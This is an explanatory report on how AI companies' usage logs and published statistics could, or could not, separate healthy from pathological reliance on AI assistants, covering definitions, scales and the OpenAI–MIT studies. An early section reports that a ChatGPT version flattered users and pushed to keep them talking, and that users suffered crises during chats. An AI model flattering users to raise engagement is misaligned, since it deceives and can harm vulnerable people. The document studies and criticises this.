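# Usage disclosures that could separate healthy from pathological reliance on AI assistants

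## The usage records AI companies hold and the call to publish them

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers messages in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use one every week, for schoolwork, computer code, recipes, medical questions or companionship. Many of them rely on it regularly for some task, advice or comfort, and there is nothing wrong with that. But some people seem unable to stop, or keep using it while their health, relationships or obligations suffer. No medical diagnosis covers that condition, so "pathological reliance" is only a description.

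The companies that run AI assistants keep detailed records of how people use them but publish little of this data. Since 2025, former employees, lawyers and researchers have pressed them to publish more, hoping the right statistics would show how many people are in trouble and whether that number is growing. Whether any statistic could show this depends first on what the records contain.

### What a log contains

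When a user sends a message, the company's servers typically log the account, the time, the text of the message and the reply, the model version, and the device or app. The account is linked to further information about the user. OpenAI's guide to its public usage data lists the subscription plan, the country and the user's self-declared age.

Anyone with the log can count how many messages a person sends, on how many days of the month, and at what hours of the night, without reading the chats. Measuring minutes and sessions takes another step, because a time stamp records only when a message was sent. The analyst has to pick a limit, say 30 minutes, and treat any longer silence as the end of a session. If someone writes at 21:00, 21:10, 21:35 and 23:00, a 30-minute limit gives one session of 35 minutes and a single separate message, while a 90-minute limit gives one session of two hours.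 Both counts are legitimate, so a published figure for minutes means little without the limit used to calculate it.

OpenAI has had counts of this kind for years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team. That month OpenAI tested several candidate versions of its model on some users, and those who got the version staff called HH were more likely to return daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on a Friday, then decided by Sunday to withdraw it after loud complaints.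 A higher return rate does not show whether an assistant has become more useful or more flattering.

To learn what people talk about at this scale, companies process the text with a classifier, an automated test, usually itself a language model, that labels each message. OpenAI's test for work use, for instance, is a short written instruction to judge whether the last message in a conversation is likely to be part of a job and to answer only 1 or 0. These labels are inferences, so they are more prone to error than time stamps.

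A company also detects only the problems its classifiers are built to find. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators in the spring of 2025 were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. By then the company had already been tracking usage by the hour for about two years.

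### How to read the figures

If ten users spend 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 800 minutes a week with an assistant, the average is 100 minutes, though nine of them spend 60 or less. The median, or middle value, is 20. If the last user doubles to 1,600 minutes, the average rises to 180 and the median stays at 20. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that people in general were using the assistant 80% more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than they did at the start. That figure alone doesn't show whether nearly everyone writes somewhat more or a few people write many times as much while most stay the same.

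High percentiles show how much the heaviest users use an AI assistant. Among 1,000 users ranked by weekly minutes, the 99th percentile is the value that 990 do not exceed, and the ten above it are the top 1%. If sheer quantity of use does harm, this group is the place to look for it, and the median will not show it.

A percentage depends on its denominator, the total it is measured against. Suppose ten users send 1,000 messages in a week, and one of them sends 50 that suggest distress. That is 10% of users and 5% of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which contains the company's first such figures, estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Neither measure is more correct, but comparing one company's share of users with another company's share of messages is meaningless.

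Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages with some feature in a given period, and the period matters as much as the denominator. If one user in a group of ten shows distress each week, the weekly prevalence is 10%. Over four weeks, the prevalence is still 10% if it is the same person every week, but 40% if it is a different person each time. A weekly figure alone therefore cannot distinguish one person in distress for a month from four people in distress for a week each, which is a problem when studying persistent patterns.

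Rare conditions are also hard to measure, as OpenAI illustrates with medical testing. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, testing all 10,000 produces about 100 false positives and at most one true positive. A small change in how strict the test is can therefore change the published rate a great deal, even when nothing has changed among users.

### How the demand arose

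In 2025, reporters and lawyers brought the harm to light one case at a time. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had signed up for help with schoolwork, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Nobody outside the company could say how many other cases there were, or whether such crises were becoming more or less common.

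Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI and left in late 2024, studied the full record of Allan Brooks's chats, about a million words (Fortune, 2025). Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, had spiralled into paranoia for around three weeks. A complete log like this lets a reader follow one person's decline day by day, but it doesn't show how many others are declining in the same way.

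OpenAI had begun to study the wider question in March 2025 with *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, a one-off research project with the MIT Media Lab. On 14 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems among its users and would allow erotic content for verified adults. On 27 October OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning or unusual attachment to ChatGPT.

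The New York Times ran Adler's reply the next day, and DT Next reprinted it in reworded form as *Moral hazard*. Adler asked OpenAI for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. He pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish similar reports on other kinds of safety. He granted that those reports are imperfect, but thought they hold companies accountable and let outsiders follow progress.

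His main complaint about the October figures was that OpenAI had released them "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as Deepfake Watch quotes the original article. Altman had said that things were better, but readers could not check this from one week's rate. OpenAI did estimate that its updated model gave unsatisfactory replies 65% to 80% less often in the areas concerned. That estimate measures the model's behavior, and unsatisfactory replies could fall steeply while the number of people in distress stayed the same or rose.

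Adler's other reasons concerned trust. OpenAI had released the flattering model in April without testing for flattery, although the risk was well known and a test would have cost less than ten dollars in computing. He thought competition made such lapses likely across the industry, and cited several developers that had delayed, weakened or apparently broken their own safety promises. He therefore doubted that voluntary reports would be enough and thought laws might be necessary.

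### The first criticisms

Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, quoted an earlier warning of Adler's in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". She noted that OpenAI had put its 65–80% improvement in the subtitle of the announcement. A voluntary disclosure may mislead even if every number in it is accurate, because the company also chooses which numbers to leave out and when to stop publishing.

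A few days later, three former federal consumer-protection officials, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, published a more detailed critique in a brief for Georgetown Law (2025). They objected that OpenAI had not explained why it measured psychosis and self-harm but not, for example, substance abuse, or what standards its definitions were based on. They also said it had not described in detail how it chose the conversations or committed to updating the figures. They wanted clear and consistent criteria, and measurements over time that would let the public judge whether harm was declining.

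Most of this seems right, though the complaint about method needs a qualification. OpenAI did explain that its system trades missed cases against false alarms, and it warned that the estimates might change materially. But it did not report the size of either error, so readers cannot tell how far 0.07% might be from the truth.

The company also cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, because its tools would keep changing. Nguyen and her co-authors counted this against the company too. A better classifier can indeed raise a measured rate even when usage hasn't changed. But a company can still maintain a series if it runs the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations and publishes both results, so that readers can see how much of a jump comes from the tool.

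### Who would see the figures

The Georgetown brief also proposes different disclosures for the public and for officials. The public would get summary statistics on complaints, a log of incidents, and findings on whether long sessions make the model more sycophantic. Officials would get other information, such as audits that government agencies can review and child-safety assessments that go to state attorneys general.

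Journalists, parents, users and other members of the public can use a handful of well-defined totals to compare companies, if the definitions match, and to see whether a rate goes up or down, but they cannot check whether the totals are correct.

A regulator could demand the definitions and error rates behind a published figure, have an auditor recompute the figure from the logs, ask for a breakdown by age that would be too sensitive to publish, and penalize the company if the figure turned out to be wrong.

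Approved researchers could determine whether a given pattern of use goes together with harm, which totals alone cannot show. They would need individual records with names removed and, ideally, a linked survey asking consenting users about their sleep, work, friendships and mood. Four hours of use a day might be associated with problems for one kind of user and few or none for another. Giving different audiences different levels of detail is called tiered access.

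### What companies publish regularly

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on a schedule. Neither company's regular series includes a number for distress, dependence or time spent.

OpenAI publishes a series called Signals, which it describes as "regular updates" on how individuals and businesses use ChatGPT. The edition of 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers usage through September 2026 and breaks messages down by topic, by work and private use, by region and by the user's age. The first version of the method uses a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adult accounts. The tables count messages, not users, so one person who writes a thousand times looks the same as a thousand people who each write once. OpenAI's classifier has a label for relationships and personal reflection, but the published category, "Self-expression", combines it with greetings,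 chitchat, games and role play, so readers cannot tell how much of the category is people confiding in ChatGPT.

OpenAI has more detailed figures than these. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relays a New York Times report about a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI had not released the 15% figure.

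The October 2025 estimates appear to be the only ones of their kind that OpenAI had published by early December 2026. When they came out, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* expressed hope that updated data would follow within six months or a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) covered new safety features and the merging of the California lawsuits into one proceeding, but gave no new rates. Another safety update in 2026 included OpenAI's test results on how the model replies in sensitive conversations, which measure the model's behavior rather than its users'. The Pulitzer Center reports that OpenAI has said the original estimates are uncertain and may change significantly.

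The figures Anthropic publishes regularly are about enforcement. Its first periodic report counted banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, and government requests for data. Anthropic now updates these figures every six months. For January to June 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals. The company also reports on content moderation under European law, most recently in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Someone can depend on Claude to the point of harm without breaking any rule, and so may never appear in these counts. Still, the reports show that an AI company can publish the same table every half-year.

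The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions*, an August 2026 briefing for the US Congress, found that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. This finding covers the industry as a whole and does not show what Google, Meta, Microsoft or Character.AI each publish. The briefing suggests that Congress consider funding long-term studies. Some states have begun to require reporting by law.

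## What separates healthy from pathological reliance

A law that makes companies report harmful dependence on AI has to define it first, but researchers have not settled on a definition. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. The studies often used "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" interchangeably, and eight gave no definition. Two papers from 2025 disagree on whether AI dependence is a form of addiction or something generally milder.

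### Six terms

Heavy use means spending a lot of time with the assistant, such as being in the top 1% by weekly minutes. A habit is use that has become automatic. A person with the habit opens the assistant before trying to answer a question alone, and may feel slightly uneasy when it is down. Attachment is a feeling for the assistant, ranging from looking forward to a chat to being in love with it. Each of these can occur without the others, and none is necessarily harmful.

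Dependence, problematic use and addiction are harder to distinguish. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) uses "dependence" for frequent use with a felt need for the chatbot, which need not involve loss of control or clear impairment. Problematic use is maladaptive and accompanied by distress or trouble in daily life. Addiction is more severe and lasting. The person loses control of their use, needs more and more of it (tolerance), feels bad without it (withdrawal) and continues despite the consequences.

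It makes more sense to ask about need and harm separately than to rank them on one scale. Vasiliu pictures problematic use, dependence and addiction as a pyramid, in that order from base to top. The order is awkward because a person can be dependent in this sense and still function well, as people who depend on glasses do, whereas problematic use by definition involves distress or impairment. Pathological reliance therefore covers problematic use and addiction, but dependence only where the person has lost control or come to harm.

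People also depend on assistants for different things. Dagnino and colleagues sort the literature into compulsive use, overreliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. A student who can no longer start an essay without ChatGPT may have no emotional attachment to it, so counting affectionate messages would not detect that student's reliance.

### The nearest official model

With no diagnosis for chatbot use, the closest official model is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization includes in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens (2026), in *Gaming disorder*, a guide for family doctors, reproduce the criteria. A diagnosis requires all of these:

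- a persistent pattern of gaming in which the person has impaired control over it (over when to start, how often, how long, when to stop), gives it increasing priority until it comes before other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates despite consequences such as family conflict or poor grades;
- an extended period, for example 12 months, though a doctor may diagnose sooner, for example after six months, if the case is severe;
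- no other mental disorder, substance or medication that explains the behavior better;
- significant distress, or significant impairment in family life, friendships, education, work or another important area.

The requirements don't include a number of hours. Cravings, failed attempts to cut down and a need to play more and more are listed separately as signs that patients may show.

The American manual, DSM-5, proposes a diagnosis of internet gaming disorder but does not yet formally recognize it. The diagnosis requires five of nine symptoms over 12 months. A person could reach five with preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, failed attempts to control their gaming and playing to relieve a bad mood, none of which is itself a loss at school, at work or among friends. A company that used the DSM-5 list would therefore count some people whom the ICD-11 would exclude.

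A case study in the doctors' guide shows that much of the evidence for a diagnosis would not appear in any usage log. Ben, a 22-year-old law student, keeps a diary for a week. On Friday he plays World of Warcraft from eight in the evening until six in the morning, which the game's servers would record. That session alone would not give a doctor grounds for a diagnosis, but the diary also lists 12 to 24 cans of beer a day, missed classes, a fight in a tutorial and an invitation he declined with an excuse.

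For chatbots, Vasiliu suggests four features as a provisional guide: loss of control, impairment, use of the chatbot to manage moods or distress, and persistence despite known consequences. All but mood management closely match the ICD-11. On its own, that new feature also describes many people who talk to an assistant after a bad day without harm.

### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure problematic use with scales, which are questionnaires scored by adding up the answers. Vasiliu found at least seven for chatbots. The PUCAI-6 has six items, covering preoccupation, loss of control, escape from moods, tolerance, withdrawal and conflict with daily life. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items, including one about anxiety or discomfort when no chatbot is available. The five-item Dependence on AI Scale covers, among other things, worry about one's relevance and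 performance, the need to keep up an image and fear of becoming obsolete, which sounds more like career anxiety than dependence.

Most of the validation so far is statistical. In a study of 1,040 Taiwanese adults, for instance, responses to the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale were consistent across items and similar when people took it again. Such tests show that a scale measures something stable, but not that high scorers are being harmed. Showing harm would require comparing the scores with clinical interviews, or with what has happened to people's sleep, grades and jobs. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, as *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* points out, so anyone who uses it to report a percentage of "dependent" students has to choose their own threshold.

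Many of the scales also combine different things in a single score. Dagnino and colleagues describe one that includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A high scorer might be compulsive, lonely or just satisfied with the product.

Most scales take their criteria from research on other addictions, and one study borrowed seven items from a fast-food addiction scale. Vasiliu sees a risk of circularity, since a questionnaire modeled on addiction will make whatever it measures look like an addiction. For example, a gambler who needs bigger stakes for the same thrill shows tolerance, which is a warning sign, but people may use an assistant more because it has become better at their work. The Generative AI Dependency Scale, which its developers tested on 1,333 people in the United States and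 Singapore, leaves tolerance out, according to *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*. The scale in *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* includes it as one of five dimensions.

People's own sense of being dependent does not match the scales well either. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Even the 74 who agreed that they were dependent scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of the existing dependence scales. They used chatbots more often than the other respondents (typically several times a day, against several times a week) and reported a steeper rise in use, but their sessions were similar in length.

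Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales fail to capture how young adults experience dependence, but the low scores may instead be roughly right. When these respondents called themselves dependent, they mostly meant that they turned to AI first, handed it their homework and decisions, and felt their skills slipping. Only five of the 74 used it for companionship. Some respondents may therefore have a habit they dislike rather than a condition that harms them.

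### How OpenAI and Anthropic define it

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement gives an example of what its test for emotional reliance treats as concerning: a user who shows possible signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to the ICD-11's criteria of growing priority and impairment, but it leaves out control and sets no minimum duration.

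But the estimate that OpenAI published alongside it counts users who show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which doesn't mention harm. Readers cannot tell whether the flagged users had neglected anyone or had only told ChatGPT that they loved it. OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging the model's replies, but that figure doesn't measure how reliably anyone can recognize an overreliant user.

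Anthropic's definition is far more detailed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) prints the full instructions that a language model used to rate Claude conversations for "reliance and dependency" on a four-level scale.

| Level | Meaning | An example from the instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The AI is one tool among many, and the user functions normally without it | A contented introvert with a few close friends asks for help with a Python bug |
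| Mild | Habitual checking or discomfort without the AI, but no real dysfunction | A medical student now feels odd studying alone |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without the AI, and distress when it is unavailable | Someone anxious about a conflict with their boss comes back three times in a day |
| Severe | Unable to function without the AI | Someone asks whether to get out of bed, what to wear and whether to eat, over 60 messages |

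The instructions tell the rater to ask, above all, "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" If the user can function normally without it, the rating is "none", however much they use it. Long conversations, frequent sessions, questions about every part of life and sharing vulnerable feelings do not raise the rating. Neither does affection for the AI, because Sharma and colleagues rate attachment on a separate scale, which runs up to users who no longer know who they are without the AI.

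So the two companies would flag different people. Someone who has no feelings about Claude but can't send an email until Claude has checked it may be dependent by Anthropic's scale, but would not be flagged by OpenAI's test for emotional reliance. A man in love with ChatGPT whose job and friendships are intact is attached but not dependent by Anthropic's scales. He is not a concern by OpenAI's stated definition, though he might well be counted in its published estimate.

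Anthropic's scale separates use from harm better than the other scale, but it is hard to apply. One example at the moderate level is a person with chronic anxiety who has talked to the AI three or four times a week for six months. This person also sees a therapist, has a supportive partner, and manages without the AI, though less easily. The scale also excludes people who process their emotions with the AI at length but keep other support and function normally, so a careful rater could defend either rating this person as moderate or excluding them.

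The rater also has access to only one conversation at a time, a limit Sharma and colleagues accepted to protect privacy. Three visits in a day, or six months of visits, affect the rating only if the user mentions them. In tests of all the study's scales, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient measure on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate", and the line between those two levels is where a habit becomes a problem.

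### Overreliance in companion apps

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose listing behaviors and harms separately. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, and list 14 behaviors that may be signs of it. A second list has 35 harms, including distress, loss of confidence and isolation. A harm counts only if the conversation links it to the AI, so distress about a bad day at work would not count just because the user told a chatbot about it.

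They applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, and found the behaviors in six times as many conversations as the harms. Much of that gap comes from the two most common behaviors on the first list, telling the AI about one's private life and treating it as a real companion. These made up over 60% of all instances, and most people who use a companion app probably do both. The lists also overlap, since "emotional dependence" is a behavior on the first and "dependency" is a harm on the second.

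Two of the 14 behaviors come close to the ICD-11 criteria: returning compulsively after trying to stop, which appeared once in the whole collection, and no longer needing to talk to other people, which appeared five times. None of the automated classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues tried detected either behavior, although they found satisfactory ways to detect the other 12. With so few examples, this failure does not prove that classifiers can't learn to detect the two. The small number of examples does suggest that people seldom tell a chatbot about such behavior, and a company that relies on the text of conversations will mostly find users expressing affection and confiding in the chatbot.

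### Five hard cases

A programmer who works with an assistant for ten hours a day would rank near the top of users by time spent. Whether that reliance is healthy depends on whether they can stop when the working day ends, whether their sleep and family life suffer, and whether they could still do the job during an outage. One programmer told Milton and colleagues that their coding skills had begun to atrophy because they now spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, and Sharma and colleagues do not consider losing a skill in this way to be, in itself, a loss of power over one's life. It becomes one if the programmer still needs the skill. Logs record the hours, and a classifier can label the conversations as work. Use late at night or at weekends is weak evidence of a problem, since a deadline produces the same pattern.

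The opposite mistake is likely with a housebound person for whom the assistant is the main company. They may write that nobody else listens to them, and this may be true. Nguyen and colleagues list a user's statement that the AI makes them feel less lonely among their signs of overreliance, so a classifier built on that list would flag this person for getting some benefit. Whether the reliance is healthy depends on whether the assistant replaced human contact or filled a gap that was already there. If the person now turns away visitors who used to come, the reliance has become unhealthy. Logs don't record visits, so someone reading them can't tell which happened unless the person describes what changed.

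Someone who has talked to an assistant every evening for two months since a death is well short of the ICD-11's 12 months, and of its six months for severe cases. Grief may also explain the behavior better than any disorder. But waiting a year to look would be a mistake. Ben, the law student in Hadinata and colleagues' guide, took up gaming to cope with a breakup, and at first he played only with friends and kept up his hiking and basketball. Whether the reliance is healthy depends on whether the evening talks tail off as the grief eases, and whether the person is eating, sleeping and seeing people. A company can tell whether the talks tail off from several months of logs, but not from a single week's statistic. It cannot see whether the person is eating, sleeping and seeing people.

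Usage time is a poor measure of reliance driven by obsessive doubts. Suppose a man asks an assistant forty times a day whether he locked the door or offended a colleague, and each answer reassures him for only a few minutes. At a minute a visit, he uses the assistant for 40 minutes a day. If the visits are spread evenly over 16 waking hours, they come 24 minutes apart. A company that ends a session after 30 minutes of silence would count one session of more than 15 hours, while a company that ends it after five minutes would count forty. Someone who looks up forty facts for work would produce the same pattern in the logs. To tell the two apart, the company would have to link conversations and notice that the question is always the same. Even then, it couldn't see whether he is able to resist asking or how much the doubts disrupt his life. A doctor might diagnose obsessive-compulsive disorder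 rather than anything to do with AI, because the ICD-11 rules out gaming disorder when another disorder explains the behavior better. That is sensible for a diagnosis, but a statistic meant to find people in trouble should still include him.

The teenager who talks to an assistant for twenty minutes a day and has dropped their friends may be the worst off of the five, but a count of heavy users would miss them. This case fits OpenAI's definition if the friendships ended because of the assistant, but they may have ended for other reasons. In a study cited by Vasiliu that surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A depressed teenager might withdraw from friends first and turn to a chatbot afterwards. Logs record how long the teenager used the assistant and perhaps their stated age,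 but include the lost friends only if the teenager mentions them. The order of events would have to come from the teenager, a parent or a survey.

### Turning ordinary behavior into illness

Some critics think the search for pathological reliance is misguided. Vasiliu reports that they see a moral panic like those over other new technologies, and find no convincing evidence that chatbot use is associated with impaired control, distress or impairment. Gaming research gives them some support, even though gaming disorder is an official diagnosis. The *Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder* warns that researchers have reached little consensus on the disorder, that no reliable prevalence rates exist, and that in principle none of the popular measures has been clinically validated. It adds that people commonly play games to cope with anxiety or depression, and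 that nobody has established whether gaming causes these problems or results from them.

A wrong label can also do harm. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage human contact when a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. This may be good for the teenager, but it may only remind the housebound person of contact they can't have.

The usual reply is that the criterion is impairment rather than use. The ICD-11 requires it, and Anthropic's exclusions apply the same principle to chatbots. Some people seem to meet this criterion. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modeled on one idol, and spent about two hours a day with them while his sleep and work suffered. He had a history of depression, and one case cannot establish a new disorder or even show that the chatbot was the cause. But his distress was real, and as noted in the journalists'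 guide, people don't need a diagnosis to seek help.

This reply works for a doctor, who can ask about sleep and work. A company that publishes statistics from its logs doesn't have that information, and if it counts attachment or hours and presents the result as harm, the critics are right about its figures. The criteria fall into three groups, based on what logs contain.

Logs can show:

- how often, at what hours and for how many months someone uses the assistant;
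- whether that person's use is rising, steady or falling;
- how many times a day they come back, if the limit that ends a session is short enough.

Logs can hint at:

- impaired control, when someone writes that they have tried to stop and failed;
- growing priority over other activities, when use spreads into the night or into school hours;
- attachment, through affectionate or exclusive language;
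- distress without the assistant, through what people write after an outage;
- continued use despite harm, when someone mentions the harm and carries on.

Logs cannot show:

- whether sleep, work, schooling or friendships have in fact got worse;
- whether another disorder, a bereavement or the person's circumstances explain the behavior better;
- whether the assistant caused the damage;
- how the person would cope without it.

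## How use is distributed: time, frequency and the heaviest users

Suppose everyone on service A talks to an assistant for 20 minutes a day. On service B, 95% of users talk to one for 10 minutes a day and the other 5% for 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. Both companies can truthfully report an average of 20 minutes, because 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 210 = 20. But on service B, the heaviest 5% of users account for 10.5 of those 20 minutes, or 52.5% of all the time spent there.

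| | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average minutes a day | 20 | 20 |
| Median | 20 | 10 |
| 99th percentile | 20 | 210 |
| Share of all time, top 1% of users | 1% | 10.5% |
| Share of all time, top 5% | 5% | 52.5% |
| Share of all time, top 10% | 10% | 55% |

The median is even less useful than the average here, because it makes B look less heavily used. The top 5%'s share of time does separate the two services, but it can mislead if published without the daily minutes it is based on. If 95% of users spent one minute a day and 5% spent 21, the top 5% would again account for 52.5% of the time, though nobody would be using the service for even half an hour a day.

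### The candidate statistics

A company could compute all of these from time stamps:

- Percentiles of daily minutes: take every user who was active in a month, divide each one's minutes by the number of days in the month, and report the values at the 50th, 90th, 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles.
- Concentration: rank the same users by minutes and report what share of all minutes belongs to the top 1%, 5% and 10%.
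- Long sessions: report the share of sessions that last more than one hour and more than three.
- Days active: report the share of users who use the service on one day of the week, on two, and so on up to seven.
- Night use: report the share of minutes that fall between midnight and five in the morning, in the user's local time.

Small choices in these definitions can change the results a lot. Someone who uses an assistant for three hours every Sunday and at no other time averages 26 minutes a day over four weeks if the company divides by all days, but 180 if it divides only by days of use. Either method is defensible, and the figures for days active would show how common such users are.

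Long sessions are harder to summarize. Three hours is an obvious threshold because, as Milton and colleagues note, laws in some US states require companion chatbots to warn users after that long. If a user has forty one-minute sessions and one three-hour session in a week, the long session makes up 2% of their sessions and 82% of their time. A company that wanted a small number would publish the share of sessions. The share of users who had at least one long session in the week is easier to interpret than either measure.

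Measuring night use as a share of a person's total use has a similar problem. Someone who uses the assistant only for ten minutes at two in the morning has a night share of 100%, while someone who uses it for five hours a day, including one hour after midnight, has a share of 20%. It would be better to count the users who are active after midnight on, say, four or more nights a week, although this count would include night-shift workers such as nurses and security guards.

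### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

Much of the public evidence on heavy users of an assistant comes from OpenAI's one-off project with the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes its two parts, an analysis of real ChatGPT use that began in late 2024 and a 28-day trial with paid volunteers.

The analysis compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. "Power users" were those who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any one day, and anyone who qualified once stayed in the group until the study ended. The control group was a random sample of voice users. This definition of a heavy user is odd because it counts messages rather than minutes, and a single very busy day is enough to qualify. The cutoff is also a fixed number of people rather than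 a percentile, so it covers a smaller share of users as the feature grows.

OpenAI then ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, producing about 36 million classifications without anyone reading the text. Five broad classifiers covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. Twenty narrower ones covered specific behavior, such as a user seeking comfort, a user preferring the chatbot to people for emotional talks, or ChatGPT calling the user "honey". Power users tended to trigger all of the classifiers more often than the control group, and some more than twice as often.

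But the power users differed widely. Phang and colleagues took the roughly 6,000 who spoke mostly English with ChatGPT and ranked them by how often they triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, most of these people had triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Only the top tenth of the ranking triggered it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. So most of the heaviest voice users showed few signs of using ChatGPT for comfort or company, and a count of heavy users would mostly include people like them.

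The researchers followed the same roughly 6,000 users for three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional content held steady or fell for most and rose for a small minority.

A short survey of both groups in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. In both groups, only a minority saw ChatGPT as a friend. Answering was voluntary, however, and the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the people it was meant for.

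### The 28-day trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and paid $100 to each of the 981 who finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a formal voice or a warmer "engaging" voice, and also to one of three tasks: a personal topic every day, an impersonal topic every day, or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, as well as loneliness and contact with family and friends, which usage logs don't contain.

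Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, with individual averages ranging from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten equal groups by total time. In the highest groups, contact with other people fell significantly over the month, while emotional dependence and problematic use rose. After adjusting for initial loneliness, Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month.

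These links are real but weak. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.217, which means that less than 5% of the variation in one is associated with variation in the other. Emotional dependence was also generally low, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

The trial also can't show that the extra time caused the harm. Its registered questions were whether the type of voice and the type of conversation affect well-being, so the researchers assigned those at random but let people choose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum. The heavier users therefore differed from the lighter users in more than their use of ChatGPT. For example, participants who had less social contact at the start tended to use it slightly more.

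Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting levels, age and gender, but not for everything that happened during the month. A participant whose partner moved out in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer and also see fewer people. In the data, this person would look like someone whose friends had drifted away because of the chatbot. An experiment would have to assign usage time at random to separate the two cases, for instance by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a daily limit.

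The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely and less sociable by the end, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

The random assignment does show that the product's design affects how long people use it. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, those with the formal voice 5.56 and those with text 4.35. People who could choose their topic talked for longer than people with set topics. The most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, so whether someone becomes one of the heaviest users depends partly on the product's design.

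The effect of voice on well-being is less clear. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded with longer daily use. The voice also changed how long people talked, so adjusting for time undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

Among participants who spent a lot of time with ChatGPT, emotional dependence rose more steeply with time for those assigned impersonal topics than for those who chose their topics freely. This is a problem for any company that hopes to identify people at risk by what they talk about.

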